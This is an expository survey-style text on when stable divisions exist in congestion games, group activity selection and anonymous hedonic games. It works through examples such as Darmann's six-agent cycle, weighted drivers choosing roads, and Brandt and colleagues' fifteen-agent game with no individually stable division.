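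Suppose three people have computing jobs that take 3, 2 and 1 hours, and two identical machines to run them on. Each person waits until their machine has finished all its jobs. If they choose machines in order from the longest job to the shortest, the 2-hour and 1-hour jobs share a machine, and everybody waits three hours. If they choose in the opposite order, the 3-hour job joins the 1-hour job, whose owner can then wait three hours instead of four by switching machines.

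Without such an order, agents may need a very long time to reach an equilibrium. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) reports games with weights of only 1 and 2 in which the number of best replies can grow faster than any polynomial.

Agents with unequal weights may also differ in how much they like each task. Suppose agent i gets v_t(w) + b_{i,t} on task t, so extra weight affects everyone on the task equally. Mavronicolas and colleagues proved that up to three such agents always have a stable division, although their best replies may cycle. The three-agent game above doesn't fit this form, because extra weight on task 2 lowers agent 2's payoff fifteen times as much as agent 1's.

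Even this form does not guarantee a stable division when there are more agents. Milchtaich constructed a game with eight agents and five tasks that has none. One agent chooses between tasks 3 and 4, and whichever it chooses, four other agents respond in ways that make it prefer the task it didn't choose.

A stable division exists for any number of agents if crowding lowers utility in proportion to the weight w on a task t, so that agent i gets b_{i,t} − a_t·w. When agents i and j share a task, i loses a_t·w_j and j loses a_t·w_i. Multiplying each agent's utility by its weight makes both losses a_t·w_i·w_j. Because these losses are equal, the game has a potential function. Each improving move raises this function by the mover's gain times its weight.

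In another natural form, each agent receives its value for the task divided by the total weight of the agents doing it, as in the earlier example with tasks A and B but with agents of unequal weight. A stable division always exists for three agents. Whether one always exists for more than three was still an open question when Milchtaich reviewed it in 2009.

### Strong and weak fish

The animals in Milchtaich's feeding example can also differ in competitive strength, as experiments had found among sticklebacks, cichlids, mallards and goldfish. A fish that eats twice as fast as another takes twice as much food from its companions, so it has twice the weight in the model.

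Suppose fish share the food at each patch in proportion to their weights. A fish of weight w_i at a patch with food F and total weight w gets w_i·F/w. Its own weight is the same everywhere, so it looks for the patch with the highest F/w. If the fish differ only in weight, they all compare patches using the same function, F/w, and a stable arrangement exists for any number of patches.

A stable distribution of fish across patches may not exist if there are at least three patches and the fish also differ in their tastes or in how much they fear predators. The three-agent game is an example. All three fish like the food at patch 3 equally. At patch 2, fish 1 finds little food it likes but values the shelter at 1/4, while fish 2 likes the food but fears predators, which lowers the patch's value to it by 3/20. Fish 3 likes the food at patch 1 two thirds as much as the food at patch 3.

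Milinski's tank had only two feeding places, so even unequal fish with different tastes would have had a stable arrangement. In 1991, Cézilly and Boy simulated such a tank with six fish of two types, one eating twice as fast as the other. The simulated fish learned from experience how much food each end offered. Averaged over 500 runs, the weight at each end quickly approached its stable level, which was proportional to the food there.

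The number of fish at each end need not be proportional to the food. Suppose three fish have weight 2, three have weight 1, and one end supplies two thirds of the food. In a stable arrangement, the total weight is 6 at the richer end and 3 at the other. The three strong fish can all be at the richer end and the three weak ones at the other, which puts three fish at each end. Alternatively, two of each type can be at the richer end, which puts four fish there and two at the other.

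### Agents who need several resources

The theorem also assumes that each agent chooses a single task. An agent that needs several resources at once chooses a bundle of them, and its cost is the sum of its costs for the individual resources. A robot in GRAPE-S may have several skills, but it uses only one at a time, so it still makes a single choice.

When agents value resources differently, two agents are enough to rule out a stable outcome. In an example from Ackermann and colleagues, driver 1 can take either road x or both y and z. Driver 2 can take either road y or both x and z. Their travel times in minutes are as follows:

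| Road | Driver 1 alone | Driver 1 sharing | Driver 2 alone | Driver 2 sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 21 | 1 | 21 |
| y | 12 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| z | 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Sharing a road always takes longer than driving on it alone, so both drivers have social inhibition on every road. But in each of the four possible outcomes, one of them wants to switch roads.

| Driver 1's route | Driver 2's route | Driver 1's time | Driver 2's time | Who switches |
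|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | 20 | 5 | Driver 1, to get 19 |
| y and z | y | 19 | 15 | Driver 2, to get 11 |
| y and z | x and z | 22 | 11 | Driver 1, to get 21 |
| x | x and z | 21 | 24 | Driver 2, to get 5 |

The same times arise if both drivers are equally fast but driver 1 has a lorry that counts as two cars. Road x, for example, would take either driver 1 minute with a load of one, 20 with two and 21 with three. So once agents choose bundles, unequal weights can prevent stability even if all agents have the same payoff function.

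In the one-at-a-time proof, only one task has an extra agent at any time, but when driver 1 leaves x for y and z, two roads gain a user at once. Ackermann and colleagues showed that the proof still works if each agent's bundles are the bases of a matroid. This means that for any two allowed bundles, the agent can replace any resource that is only in the first with some resource that is only in the second and still have an allowed bundle. An agent that may choose any three tasks from a list satisfies this condition. The drivers don't, because they have to swap one road for two.

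Under the matroid condition, if one resource in an agent's best bundle becomes too crowded, the agent only has to replace that resource. The extra user then moves from resource to resource, as in the original proof, and a polynomial number of moves leads to a stable outcome. The condition also guarantees stability for agents with unequal weights, provided that each resource has the same cost for all its users. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) describes an extension by Takazawa in which a resource's cost can depend on which agents use it.

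No weaker condition on each agent's own list of bundles guarantees a stable outcome. For any list that still violates the matroid condition after every bundle containing a smaller allowed one is removed, Ackermann and colleagues construct a game with no stable outcome in which two agents have lists of that form.

### Routes through a network

Routes usually violate the matroid condition. If all drivers have equal weights and each road is equally burdensome for all its users, Rosenthal's potential function still guarantees a stable outcome. This guarantee no longer holds when some drivers prefer motorways and others prefer scenic roads.

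Social inhibition then does not rule out any finite game. *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2015) restates a theorem that every game with finitely many players and options is equivalent to a choice of routes in some network where extra traffic never benefits anybody. The players may differ either in their costs or in their weights. Even the game of flight and pursuit, in which one agent likes company, has such a network.

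Ackermann and Skopalik (2007) proved in *On the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games* that deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete even with two drivers. They started from the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether two travellers in a network of one-way roads can each reach their destination without passing through the same junction. They replaced every junction with a small network in which two drivers would never settle.

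If the drivers meet at a junction, at least one of them wants to change route. If routes without a common junction exist, the drivers can start on those. Meeting would delay them so much that neither ever switches to a route that crosses the other's. Each switch shortens the mover's trip without delaying the other driver, so the switching eventually ends. A stable outcome therefore exists exactly when the two drivers can take routes with no common junction.

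The difficulty comes from the size of the network. With a fixed number of roads, an algorithm can decide the question in polynomial time.

### Outcomes that are almost stable

Agents may not bother to move for a small gain. When driver 1 is on y and z and driver 2 is on x and z, driver 1 could save one minute out of 22, and driver 2 could save nothing. An outcome is an α-approximate equilibrium if no agent can reduce its cost by more than a factor of α. This outcome is one for α = 22/21, or about 1.05.

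In *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) studied how large α must be for an α-approximate equilibrium to exist when agents with unequal weights choose bundles of resources and all users of a resource incur the same cost from it. They proved that games with n agents always have an n-approximate equilibrium. This guarantee is weak, since with ten agents somebody might still be able to cut their cost by 90 per cent. But it can't be much better in general, because some games have no α-approximate equilibrium for any α below a bound that grows like n/ln n.

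Guarantees are stronger when costs rise smoothly. If every cost is a polynomial of degree at most d with no negative coefficients, a d-approximate equilibrium always exists, whatever the number of agents. For linear costs (d = 1), an exactly stable outcome therefore exists. For quadratic costs, the guarantee is a factor of 2, but the worst example from Christodoulou and colleagues rules out only factors below about 1.054.

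Another way to restore stability is to make each agent's influence negligible. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) shows that an equilibrium can then exist even when players contribute unequally to congestion and the game has no potential function.

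## Agents who prefer large groups

Increasing preferences are the mirror image of social inhibition. For every agent i, every task t and every group size k of at least two,

(t, k) ≻ᵢ (t, k − 1),

where ≻ᵢ stands for "agent i strictly prefers". Such preferences are natural when the members of a group share a fixed cost, as on the bus trip, or when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as telephones did. If all the tasks are alike, everybody joins one group and nobody wants to leave. But if there are three or more different tasks, a stable division may not exist.

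When agents prefer larger groups, nobody objects to a newcomer, so Nash stability and individual stability coincide, as Darmann and colleagues point out. Every core stable division is also Nash stable, because the agents are never indifferent between two sizes of group on the same task. Under social inhibition, by contrast, every Nash stable division is core stable.

### Six agents who never settle

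Andreas Darmann constructed a game with six agents and three tasks, a, b and c, that has no stable division. Each agent would rather do nothing than take an option not in its row, and for any given task it prefers a larger group.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, in a group of at least three | a, in a group of any size |
| 3 | c, in a group of at least three | b, in a group of any size |
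| 5 | a, in a group of at least three | c, in a group of any size |
| 2 | a, with at least one other agent | none |
| 4 | b, with at least one other agent | none |
| 6 | c, with at least one other agent | none |

Only agents 1, 2 and 5 are willing to do task a, only 1, 3 and 4 are willing to do b, and only 3, 5 and 6 are willing to do c. Agents 1, 3 and 5 can't be idle in a Nash stable division, because each has a task it would do even alone. So agent 1 must do a or b.

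If agent 1 is on task a, agent 2 joins it, and agent 5 then joins to make a group of three. Without agent 5, task c can't get three agents, so agent 3 has to be on task b, where agent 4 joins it. But agent 1's first choice is to be in a group of three on b, so it leaves a to join agents 3 and 4.

If agent 1 is on b, agents 3 and 4 must be there too, because agent 1 accepts b only in a group of three. Without agent 1, at most two agents will join task a, so agent 5 has to be on c, where agent 6 joins it. Agent 3 then leaves b to form a group of three on c, which is its first choice.

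So no Nash stable division exists, and therefore no core stable one does either. Agents who move one at a time can go through the following twelve-move cycle.

| Group of three | Pair | Idle | Next four moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 on a | 3 and 4 on b | 6 | 1 goes to b, 5 goes to c, 2 quits, 6 joins 5 |
| 1, 3 and 4 on b | 5 and 6 on c | 2 | 3 goes to c, 1 goes to a, 4 quits, 2 joins 1 |
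| 3, 5 and 6 on c | 1 and 2 on a | 4 | 5 goes to a, 3 goes to b, 6 quits, 4 joins 3 |

The existence proof for social inhibition relied on departures never harming the agents left behind, but here they do. When agent 1 leaves task a, agent 5 loses the group of three it came for and also leaves. Agent 2 is then alone and quits. Arrivals also cause more moves, because a larger group attracts others. Agent 5's arrival on task c brings in agent 6, and together they attract agent 3 away from task b. One move can therefore unsettle agents on several tasks at once, and agents can return to tasks they have left.

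If agents 2 and 5 could stop agent 1 from leaving a, the division in the first row would last. This kind of veto is why every game has a contractually individually stable division.

Removing any one of the six agents from Darmann's example leaves a game with a Nash stable division. Without agent 6, for instance, it is stable for agents 1, 3 and 4 to do b, agent 5 to do c alone, and agent 2 to be idle. Agent 3 would still like to do c in a group of three, but joining agent 5 would make a group of only two.

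### One or two tasks are safe

In another 1997 paper, reprinted in FEEM's *Coalitions and Networks*, Konishi, Le Breton and Weber study agents who prefer larger groups. They prove that if such agents have only two options, there is always a strong Nash equilibrium, an outcome where no set of agents can all gain by moving at the same time. This covers the case of one task plus the void task.

Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (2026), in *Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games*, prove the same result for two tasks and an outside option (here, the void task). They assume that each agent's utility is the sum of the effects of the other agents in its group, that these effects are nonnegative, and that any two agents affect each other equally. But the result holds for all increasing preferences, by an argument similar to the one for two options.

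The procedure for the two tasks, A and B, starts with every agent on A. Any agent on A who would rather do nothing quits. Once no one on A wants to quit, any group of agents who are on A or idle moves to B if all its members would gain by moving together. These two steps repeat until neither applies. Each agent moves at most twice, so the process ends.

During this process A only loses members and B only gains them, so an agent that has left A never becomes worse off afterwards. Suppose some agents could now all gain by returning to A, and consider one of the first of them to leave. When it left, all the others were still on A, so the group there was at least as large as the one they would form now. The agent left because it could do better elsewhere, and it is still doing at least as well, so it can't gain by returning. Nobody on B wants to quit either, because when they arrived they preferred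 B to doing nothing, and the group has only grown since. The final division is therefore a strong Nash equilibrium.

The argument works because all the moves go in one direction, from A through the void task to B. With three tasks, the moves can form a cycle. In Darmann's game, agent 1 leaves a for b, agent 3 leaves b for c, and agent 5 leaves c for a.

### Telling which games have a stable division

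Some games with increasing preferences and many tasks have stable divisions, but it can be hard to tell which. Darmann proved that deciding whether a Nash stable division exists is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a core stable one exists. The Nash stability result also applies to individual stability, because the two are equivalent in these games.

A computer can easily check whether a proposed division is stable, even for core stability. For each combination of task and group size, it counts the agents who would prefer that combination to what they have.

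The proof starts from exact cover, a problem known to be NP-complete. Given a list of items and a list of triples of those items, the problem is to decide whether one can choose triples so that every item is in exactly one chosen triple. For the items 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the answer is yes, because the first and last triples together contain each item exactly once.

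Darmann turns each exact cover problem into a game. Every item gets its own copy of the six-agent game, and every triple becomes an additional task. In each copy, agent 6 most prefers to do the task of a triple that contains its item, but only in a group of three. If an exact cover exists, every agent 6 can work on the task of a chosen triple, and the other five agents in each copy have a stable assignment. If there is no exact cover, at least one agent 6 has no such task, and its copy has no stable assignment. A fast test for whether a stable assignment exists would therefore also be a fast test for whether an exact cover exists.

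For core stability, the proof must prevent groups from moving together from one triple's task to another's. It therefore adds two more agents for each item, so a triple's task needs nine agents instead of three. The three agents for each item rank the triples differently, so they never all agree to switch.

These games have many tasks. Deciding whether a Nash stable division exists is much easier if the number of tasks is small and fixed. Whether an agent wants to move depends only on its own task and the size of every group, so a computer can try every combination of group sizes and check whether it can fill the groups with agents who would stay. With 100 agents and three tasks, there are 176,851 combinations.

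This method does not work for core stability, because whether a group would break away depends on which agents are on which task. Igarashi, Bredereck and colleagues (2017) proved in *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* that deciding whether a core stable division exists is NP-complete even with four tasks, although their result is for general preferences, not specifically increasing ones.

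### Agents who only approve or reject

Darmann and colleagues studied a version of the task model in which agents only approve or reject each option and like all approved options equally. An agent with increasing preferences has a minimum group size for each task and approves of that size and every larger one.

These agents always have a Nash stable division, and it is easy to find. All agents start idle, and an idle agent joins a task whenever it would approve of that task with itself included. The agents already there still approve, because their group has only grown, and they have no reason to leave, because no other option is better than one they approve of. Each move leaves one fewer agent idle, so n agents settle after at most n moves.

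Suppose the six agents in Darmann's game approve of every option they prefer to doing nothing, and are indifferent among the options they approve of. If agents 1 and 2 do a, agents 3 and 4 do b, and agents 5 and 6 do c, then all six have an option they approve of, so the division is Nash stable. If they ranked their options as before, agent 1 would leave a to form a group of three on b, leaving agent 2 alone. Because agent 1 is indifferent between the two, it stays. Indifference helps because it prevents departures, and with increasing preferences only a departure can harm anybody.

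The guarantee still holds if the agents like company on some tasks and dislike it on others, as long as they all agree on which tasks are which. The procedure first fills the tasks where they dislike company. For each of these in turn, let k be the largest number such that at least k of the remaining agents approve of doing the task in a group of k. The task goes to k of those agents, starting with any who would accept an even larger group. Nobody left over would want to join, because the group already includes every agent who was available and would accept a group of k + 1. The agents left at the end can join the other tasks one at a time, as before.

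If the agents disagree about the same task, a Nash stable division may not exist, even with approvals. An example is the single-task version of flight and pursuit, where one agent approves only of working alone and the other only of working together.

When agents have approval preferences, a core stable division exists regardless of how they feel about group size. Only idle agents can gain from a change, so letting groups of idle agents take empty tasks until no more such groups can form produces a core stable division.

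Both guarantees allow outcomes in which few or no agents have anything to do. If every agent wants at least two companions, leaving everybody idle is Nash stable, as it was for the neighbours who like skat. Deciding whether all the agents can have an option they approve of is NP-complete even with increasing preferences, again because the problem can encode exact cover. If each task has exactly three agents who would do it, and only in a group of three, giving everybody a task means choosing triples that cover every agent exactly once.

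### Rankings that still guarantee stability

Agents who rank their options are also guaranteed a Nash stable division if their rankings have a property that the 1997 paper calls order preservation. An agent that prefers task s in a group of k to task t in a group of m must still do so when both groups grow or shrink by the same number of members. Agent 1 in Darmann's game violates this condition because it prefers b to a in a group of three but a to b when alone.

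Under order preservation, one can measure how much an agent likes a task in companions. Imagine a department where people choose between word processors and want to use the same one as their colleagues. Somebody who is used to Word might switch to WordPerfect only if it would have at least three more users. In general, the agent ranks its options by

vᵢ(t) + k,

where vᵢ(t) is its own value for task t and k is the size of the group. (This leaves out tasks that an agent would never choose, because it would rather do some other task alone than do them with everybody. It also leaves out agents who don't care about company at all. They simply take their favourite task and stay there.)

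These utilities combine a common part with a constant for each agent and task, as in the earlier games where company affects everybody equally. The game therefore has a potential function, and the agents' moves end in a Nash stable division. This also holds with the void task, which is an option with a fixed value for each agent.

Stability can fail even if each agent ranks the tasks in the same order whenever the groups are equal in size. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber give an example with six agents and three tasks, a, b and c, in which no assignment is stable. Agent 4 always does a, and agents 5 and 6 always do c. If agent 3 is on b, agent 1 goes to a and agent 2 follows, which leaves agent 3 alone, so it moves to c. If agent 3 is on c, agent 1 joins it and agent 2 goes to b, and agent 3 then moves to b to join agent 2.

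Even order preservation does not guarantee stability against groups. In the central part of another of their examples, each of three agents gets the number of agents on its task plus the following value.

| | Task a | Task b | Task c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Agent 2 | −1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | −1.7 | 0.5 |

There are three Nash stable divisions, and in each of them two agents could gain by moving together.

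| Nash stable division | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Who would move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 on a, 2 on b | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 and 3, to c |
| 2 and 3 on c, 1 on a | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 and 2, to b |
| 1 and 2 on b, 3 on c | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 and 3, to a |

Each joint move leads to the division in the next row, and the last move leads back to the first division. No division is core stable, because a core stable division would also have to be Nash stable.

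### Tasks with a minimum and a maximum size

Group size sometimes matters only because a task has a minimum or maximum number of participants. For example, a course may need ten students to run and have thirty seats. Suppose agents rank the tasks and don't care how many others take part, as long as the number is within the limits.

If nobody can join a full task, there is always a division that no agent wants to leave on their own. To reach it, the agents ignore every task that needs two or more people, since nobody can start one alone, and take turns choosing their favourite of the other tasks that still have room. This works because each task's minimum is the same for everybody. In Darmann's game, agent 1 would do task a alone but agent 2 would do it only with others, so the agents can't all ignore it.

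The resulting division may be of little use, as with the robots that never start a task needing a crew. It is NP-complete to decide whether every agent can have a task it prefers to doing nothing, even if every task needs a minimum of three agents and has no maximum. The problem takes only polynomial time if no task needs more than one agent.

Groups can upset every division even when there are only three agents. Suppose the agents choose among three tasks, each of which needs at least two agents, so only one task can run at a time. Agent 1 ranks the tasks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, and agent 3 ranks them c, a, b. If the task is a, agents 2 and 3 would rather do c. If it is c, agents 1 and 2 would rather do b. If it is b, agents 1 and 3 would rather do a. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to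 a.

One way to restore stability is to let agents leave a task only if it still has enough people afterwards or nobody remains on it. Departures then harm nobody, because the agents who stay don't care about the size of their group. If a group may move whenever some of its members gain and none lose, the moves must end, for the same reason as under contractual individual stability. The resulting division is stable against both individuals and groups, and an algorithm can find such a division in polynomial time. But some agents may have to stay on tasks they want to leave. If all three agents are on a, agents 2 and 3 would still rather do c, but they can't leave because agent 1 would be alone on a task that needs two.

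## Agents with a favourite group size in between

Many people prefer a group of intermediate size. One hiker may like a party of four best and another a party of seven. Their preferences are anonymous, meaning they depend only on the size of the party, and the hikers can always start another party. Even so, some of them usually have to accept a size other than their favourite, and the size they accept affects the others.

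Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that an individually stable division always exists if every agent has single-peaked preferences over group size. The guarantee does not extend to Nash stability, so it depends on a group's members being able to refuse a newcomer.

### Building the groups from the largest favourites down

Bogomolnaia and Jackson's proof is constructive. As Brandt and colleagues describe it, all agents start alone and then move one at a time in a particular order, each with the consent of the group it joins.

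The following order does most of the work. List the agents by favourite size, largest first, and write p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ for those sizes. The first group consists of the first k agents on the list, where k is the largest number with

pₖ ≥ k.

The first group is the largest one that exceeds no member's favourite size. Each agent that joins gets closer to its favourite size, and the existing members welcome it because they do too. The remaining agents form the next group in the same way, and so on until every agent is in a group.

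No agent now wants a smaller group, because none is in a group larger than its favourite size. But an agent near the bottom of the list may be in such a small group that it would rather join a larger one, even if that takes it past its favourite size. It moves if the larger group's members agree. These moves must eventually end, for a reason given below, and the resulting division is individually stable.

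### Four agents and a chase

Suppose four agents rank the possible group sizes as follows.

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| d | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The favourite sizes in descending order are 3, 3, 2 and 1. Agents c and d form a pair. Agent b can't join them without exceeding its favourite size, so it starts a new group, and agent a does the same. The result is {a}, {b}, {c, d}.

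This division is individually stable. Agents c and d would like a third member, but a and b prefer being alone to a group of three. Agent b would like to join a, but a refuses. If b preferred a group of three to being alone, it would join c and d, and {a}, {b, c, d} would be individually stable.

The original game has two more individually stable divisions, {a}, {b, c}, {d} and {a}, {b, d}, {c}. If b and c pair up first, b has its favourite size and refuses to admit d, which is left alone, the size it likes least. The order of moves can therefore determine whether c or d ends up alone.

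Neither these divisions nor any others are Nash stable. Agent a can always leave a group and be alone, so it must be alone in any Nash stable division, which leaves five divisions to check.

| Division | Who moves if nobody can refuse |
|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | b joins a |
| {a}, {b}, {c, d} | b joins a |
| {a}, {b, c, d} | b joins a |
| {a}, {b, c}, {d} | d joins b and c |
| {a}, {b, d}, {c} | c joins b and d |

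Agent b pursues a whenever b isn't in a pair, and a can always leave, as in the two-agent game of flight and pursuit. Either c or d could be the partner b wants, but the other then joins them, making a group of three.

When every agent's favourite group size is one, no agent has a reason to seek out others. Because preferences are single-peaked, every agent must then rank the sizes in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, so all agents have the same ranking of sizes. In the task model, agents with social inhibition can still disagree about the tasks, but none of them moves to a task because others are there.

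If all agents rank group sizes the same way, a Nash stable division always exists, even if the ranking has no single peak. This follows from Rosenthal's potential function, which applies because the n possible groups can be treated as n identical tasks. When agents' rankings peak at different sizes, the same move can bring one agent closer to its favourite size and push another further away. The right to refuse newcomers protects the second agent, which is why only individual stability is guaranteed in this case.

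### Why moves by consent come to an end

Bogomolnaia and Jackson's construction needs somebody to direct the order of the moves. But Brandt and colleagues showed that if preferences are single-peaked over group size, every sequence of moves by consent ends in an individually stable division. This holds from any starting division, even if agents are indifferent between some sizes.

To prove this, suppose the moves form a cycle. Among the groups that an agent leaves during the cycle, pick one of the smallest. Call its size s and the agent that leaves it d. The s − 1 agents left behind can't leave, because their group is now smaller than any that an agent leaves during the cycle. The old group can form again only if someone joins them.

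Let x be the first agent to do so, and let t be the size of the group it comes from. Since t can't be smaller than s, and x gains by moving to a group of size s, t must be larger than s. So x prefers a smaller group to one of size t. This means t is above x's favourite size, and any larger group is no better for x than one of size t.

From then on, x can never be in a group of size t or more. When x moves, it only moves to a group it prefers. When others want to join x, it can refuse anyone who would make it worse off. If others leave and the new size is between s and t, x still prefers it to size t, because its preferences are single-peaked. If the new size is below s, x can't leave, and newcomers can only bring the group back up to s, which x also prefers to t. In a cycle, x would have to return to a group of size t, so no such x can exist, and the group that d left never forms again.

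If d was alone at first, it leaves nobody behind to join. But by the same argument, no agent goes off alone during the cycle, so no new groups form. The number of groups fell when d joined another group and can't rise afterwards, which again rules out a cycle.

The conference version of this work, *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures in Hedonic Games* (2021), had proved convergence only for agents who are never indifferent. For such agents, Brandt and colleagues later added a limit on the number of moves. A potential function shows that agents move to a larger group at most n² times. To limit the moves to smaller groups, one can count the pairs of agents who share a group. A move to a larger group adds at most n − 1 pairs, and a move to a smaller one removes at least one. Agents can therefore move to a smaller group at most n³ times, which gives a total of at most

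n² + n³

moves. For 100 agents this is 1,010,000. Brandt and colleagues left open whether a polynomial limit also holds when agents can be indifferent.

The starting point doesn't affect whether the agents settle, but it can affect how well off they end up. Suppose four agents all rank the sizes 2, 3, 4, 1. If they start together, nobody moves, because an agent that left would be alone. The group of four is therefore Nash stable, although two pairs would give everybody their favourite size. If the agents start alone, they form those pairs. Bogomolnaia and Jackson's construction always produces a weakly Pareto optimal division, which means that no other division is better for everybody. Moves in an arbitrary order from an arbitrary start don't guarantee weak Pareto optimality.

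### Fifteen agents who never settle

Without single-peakedness, an anonymous game may have no individually stable division. Bogomolnaia and Jackson gave an example with 63 agents, and other researchers repeatedly asked for a smaller one. Brandt and colleagues gave one with 15 agents, defined by the rankings below, which omit sizes that don't matter to the argument.

| Agents | Group sizes, from best to worst |
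|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 13, 12, 1, then the rest |
| 2 | 13, 3, 2, 1, 12, then the rest |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 1, then the rest |
| 5 to 15 | 13, 12, 15, 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 1 |

Agents 3 and 4 form a pair and would like a third member. Agents 5 to 15 form a group of eleven and would like one or two more members. These two groups stay where they are, while agents 1 and 2 move around them forever.

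| Agent 1 is | Agent 2 is | Next move | Change in the mover's group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| with agent 2 | with agent 1 | 2 joins 3 and 4 | 2 → 3 |
| alone | with 3 and 4 | 1 joins the eleven | 1 → 12 |
| with the eleven | with 3 and 4 | 2 joins the eleven and agent 1 | 3 → 13 |
| with the eleven and agent 2 | with the eleven and agent 1 | 1 joins 3 and 4 | 13 → 3 |
| with 3 and 4 | with the eleven | 2 goes off alone | 12 → 1 |
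| with 3 and 4 | alone | 1 joins 2 | 3 → 2 |

In the two-agent game, a veto stopped the chase because the agent that wanted to be alone could refuse its pursuer. Here every newcomer is welcome, and the instability comes from departures, which individual stability doesn't let anyone veto. Agent 1 welcomes agent 2 into its group with the eleven because it prefers a group of 13 to one of 12. But agent 2 has just left a place with agents 3 and 4, which agent 1 likes even more. When agent 1 takes that place, agent 2 is left in a group of 12, which it likes less than being alone.

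To show that no other division is stable, Brandt and colleagues first prove that the eleven must be together. Agents 3 and 4 would rather be alone than in a group of more than three. Agents 1 and 2 accept a larger group only if it has 12 or 13 members. Such a group would already include at least ten of the eleven, and its members would welcome the last. If neither agent is in such a group, agents 1 to 4 are all in groups of at most three, so each is with at most two of the eleven. At least three of the eleven are then left, and they would form a group of their own. The rest of the eleven would leave their groups of three or fewer to join them, since they prefer a group of four.

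This step explains why the example needs so many agents. If ten agents replaced the eleven, and the sizes 13 and 12 became 12 and 11, agents 1 to 4 could each form a group of three with two of the ten, and the remaining two would form a pair. Nobody would gain by leaving a group of three to join the pair, since that would just make another group of three. Agents 1 to 4 would refuse to admit a fourth member, so the division would be individually stable.

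Agents 3 and 4 must be together as well, because whenever they are apart, somebody has a welcome move. If both are alone, for example, they pair up. Each of agents 1 and 2 can then be alone, with agents 3 and 4, or with the eleven, or they can form a pair of their own. These are ten arrangements in all:

- If both are alone, they pair up.
- If both are with agents 3 and 4, the group has four members and agents 3 and 4 want to leave.
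- If one is alone and the other is with the eleven, the one that is alone joins them. This covers two arrangements.

The other six arrangements are the rows of the cycle, so no division is individually stable. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that every anonymous game with fewer than 15 agents has an individually stable division.

Agent 2's ranking is not single-peaked, because its favourite size is 13 but it would rather be alone than in a group of 12. If it liked sizes less the further they were below 13, it would stay with the other eleven after agent 1 left, and the division in the fifth row would be stable. Preferences like agent 2's can occur in practice. A rugby league side has 13 players, and someone who has come to play may prefer to go home if only 12 turn up.

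The rankings do have a peak if one shuffles the sizes. Along the line

1, 2, 3, 13, 12, 15, 14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4,

every agent's ranking is single-peaked. Brandt and colleagues call such preferences generally single-peaked, and naturally single-peaked if the sizes are in numerical order. Only natural single-peakedness guarantees stability. When an agent joins or leaves, the size of a group changes by one, so the proof needs sizes that differ by one to be neighbours on the line. On the shuffled line, a departure can take a group from 4 to 3, which are nearly at opposite ends.

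### Seven agents who can miss a stable division

Even when an individually stable division exists, agents without naturally single-peaked preferences may never reach it. Brandt and colleagues show this with a smaller version of the same game, in which three agents replace the eleven and sizes 5 and 4 replace 13 and 12.

| Agents | Group sizes, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 4, 1, then the rest |
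| 2 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 4, then the rest |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 1, then the rest |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, then the rest |

The division {1}, {3, 5, 6}, {2, 4, 7} is individually stable. Agents 3 and 4 are each in a group of three, their favourite size, and would refuse a fourth member. Agents 5, 6 and 7 would like a larger group but can't form one by moving one at a time.

If all seven agents start alone, they can reach this division in four moves. Agents 5 and 6 pair up and agent 3 joins them, then agents 4 and 7 pair up and agent 2 joins them. But four other moves lead to {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}, where agents 1 and 2 begin the same six-move cycle as before. The agents can also reach this second division from a single group of seven, if agents 1 to 4 leave it and form the two pairs.

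Once the seven agents enter the cycle, they cannot leave it. In each of its six divisions, exactly one agent can make a welcome move that improves its position, and that move continues the cycle. A random order of moves was enough to end the cycle in Milchtaich's game with three agents and three tasks, but here the order matters only before the agents enter the cycle.

### How hard it is to tell

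An anonymous game is short to write down, but it can be hard to tell whether it has a stable division. In *NP-completeness in hedonic games*, Ballester (2004) proved that deciding whether a hedonic game has a Nash stable, individually stable or core stable division is NP-complete, even when agents care only about group size. According to the survey *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012), this was the first work on the computational complexity of hedonic games.

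For Nash stability, a computer could try every combination of group sizes, as in the task model. That search was manageable because the number of tasks was small and fixed, but here the number of groups has no limit. There are 176 combinations for 15 agents and more than 190 million for 100, and the number grows faster than any polynomial. For individual stability, group sizes alone aren't enough, because members can refuse a newcomer, so it also matters who is in each group.

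When preferences are naturally single-peaked, an individually stable division always exists. If agents are also never indifferent, following their moves finds one in polynomial time. It also becomes easier to decide whether every hiker can be in a party of a size they approve of, if each approves of a range of sizes, such as three to six. For n hikers, an algorithm can decide this in a number of steps that grows no faster than n⁵.

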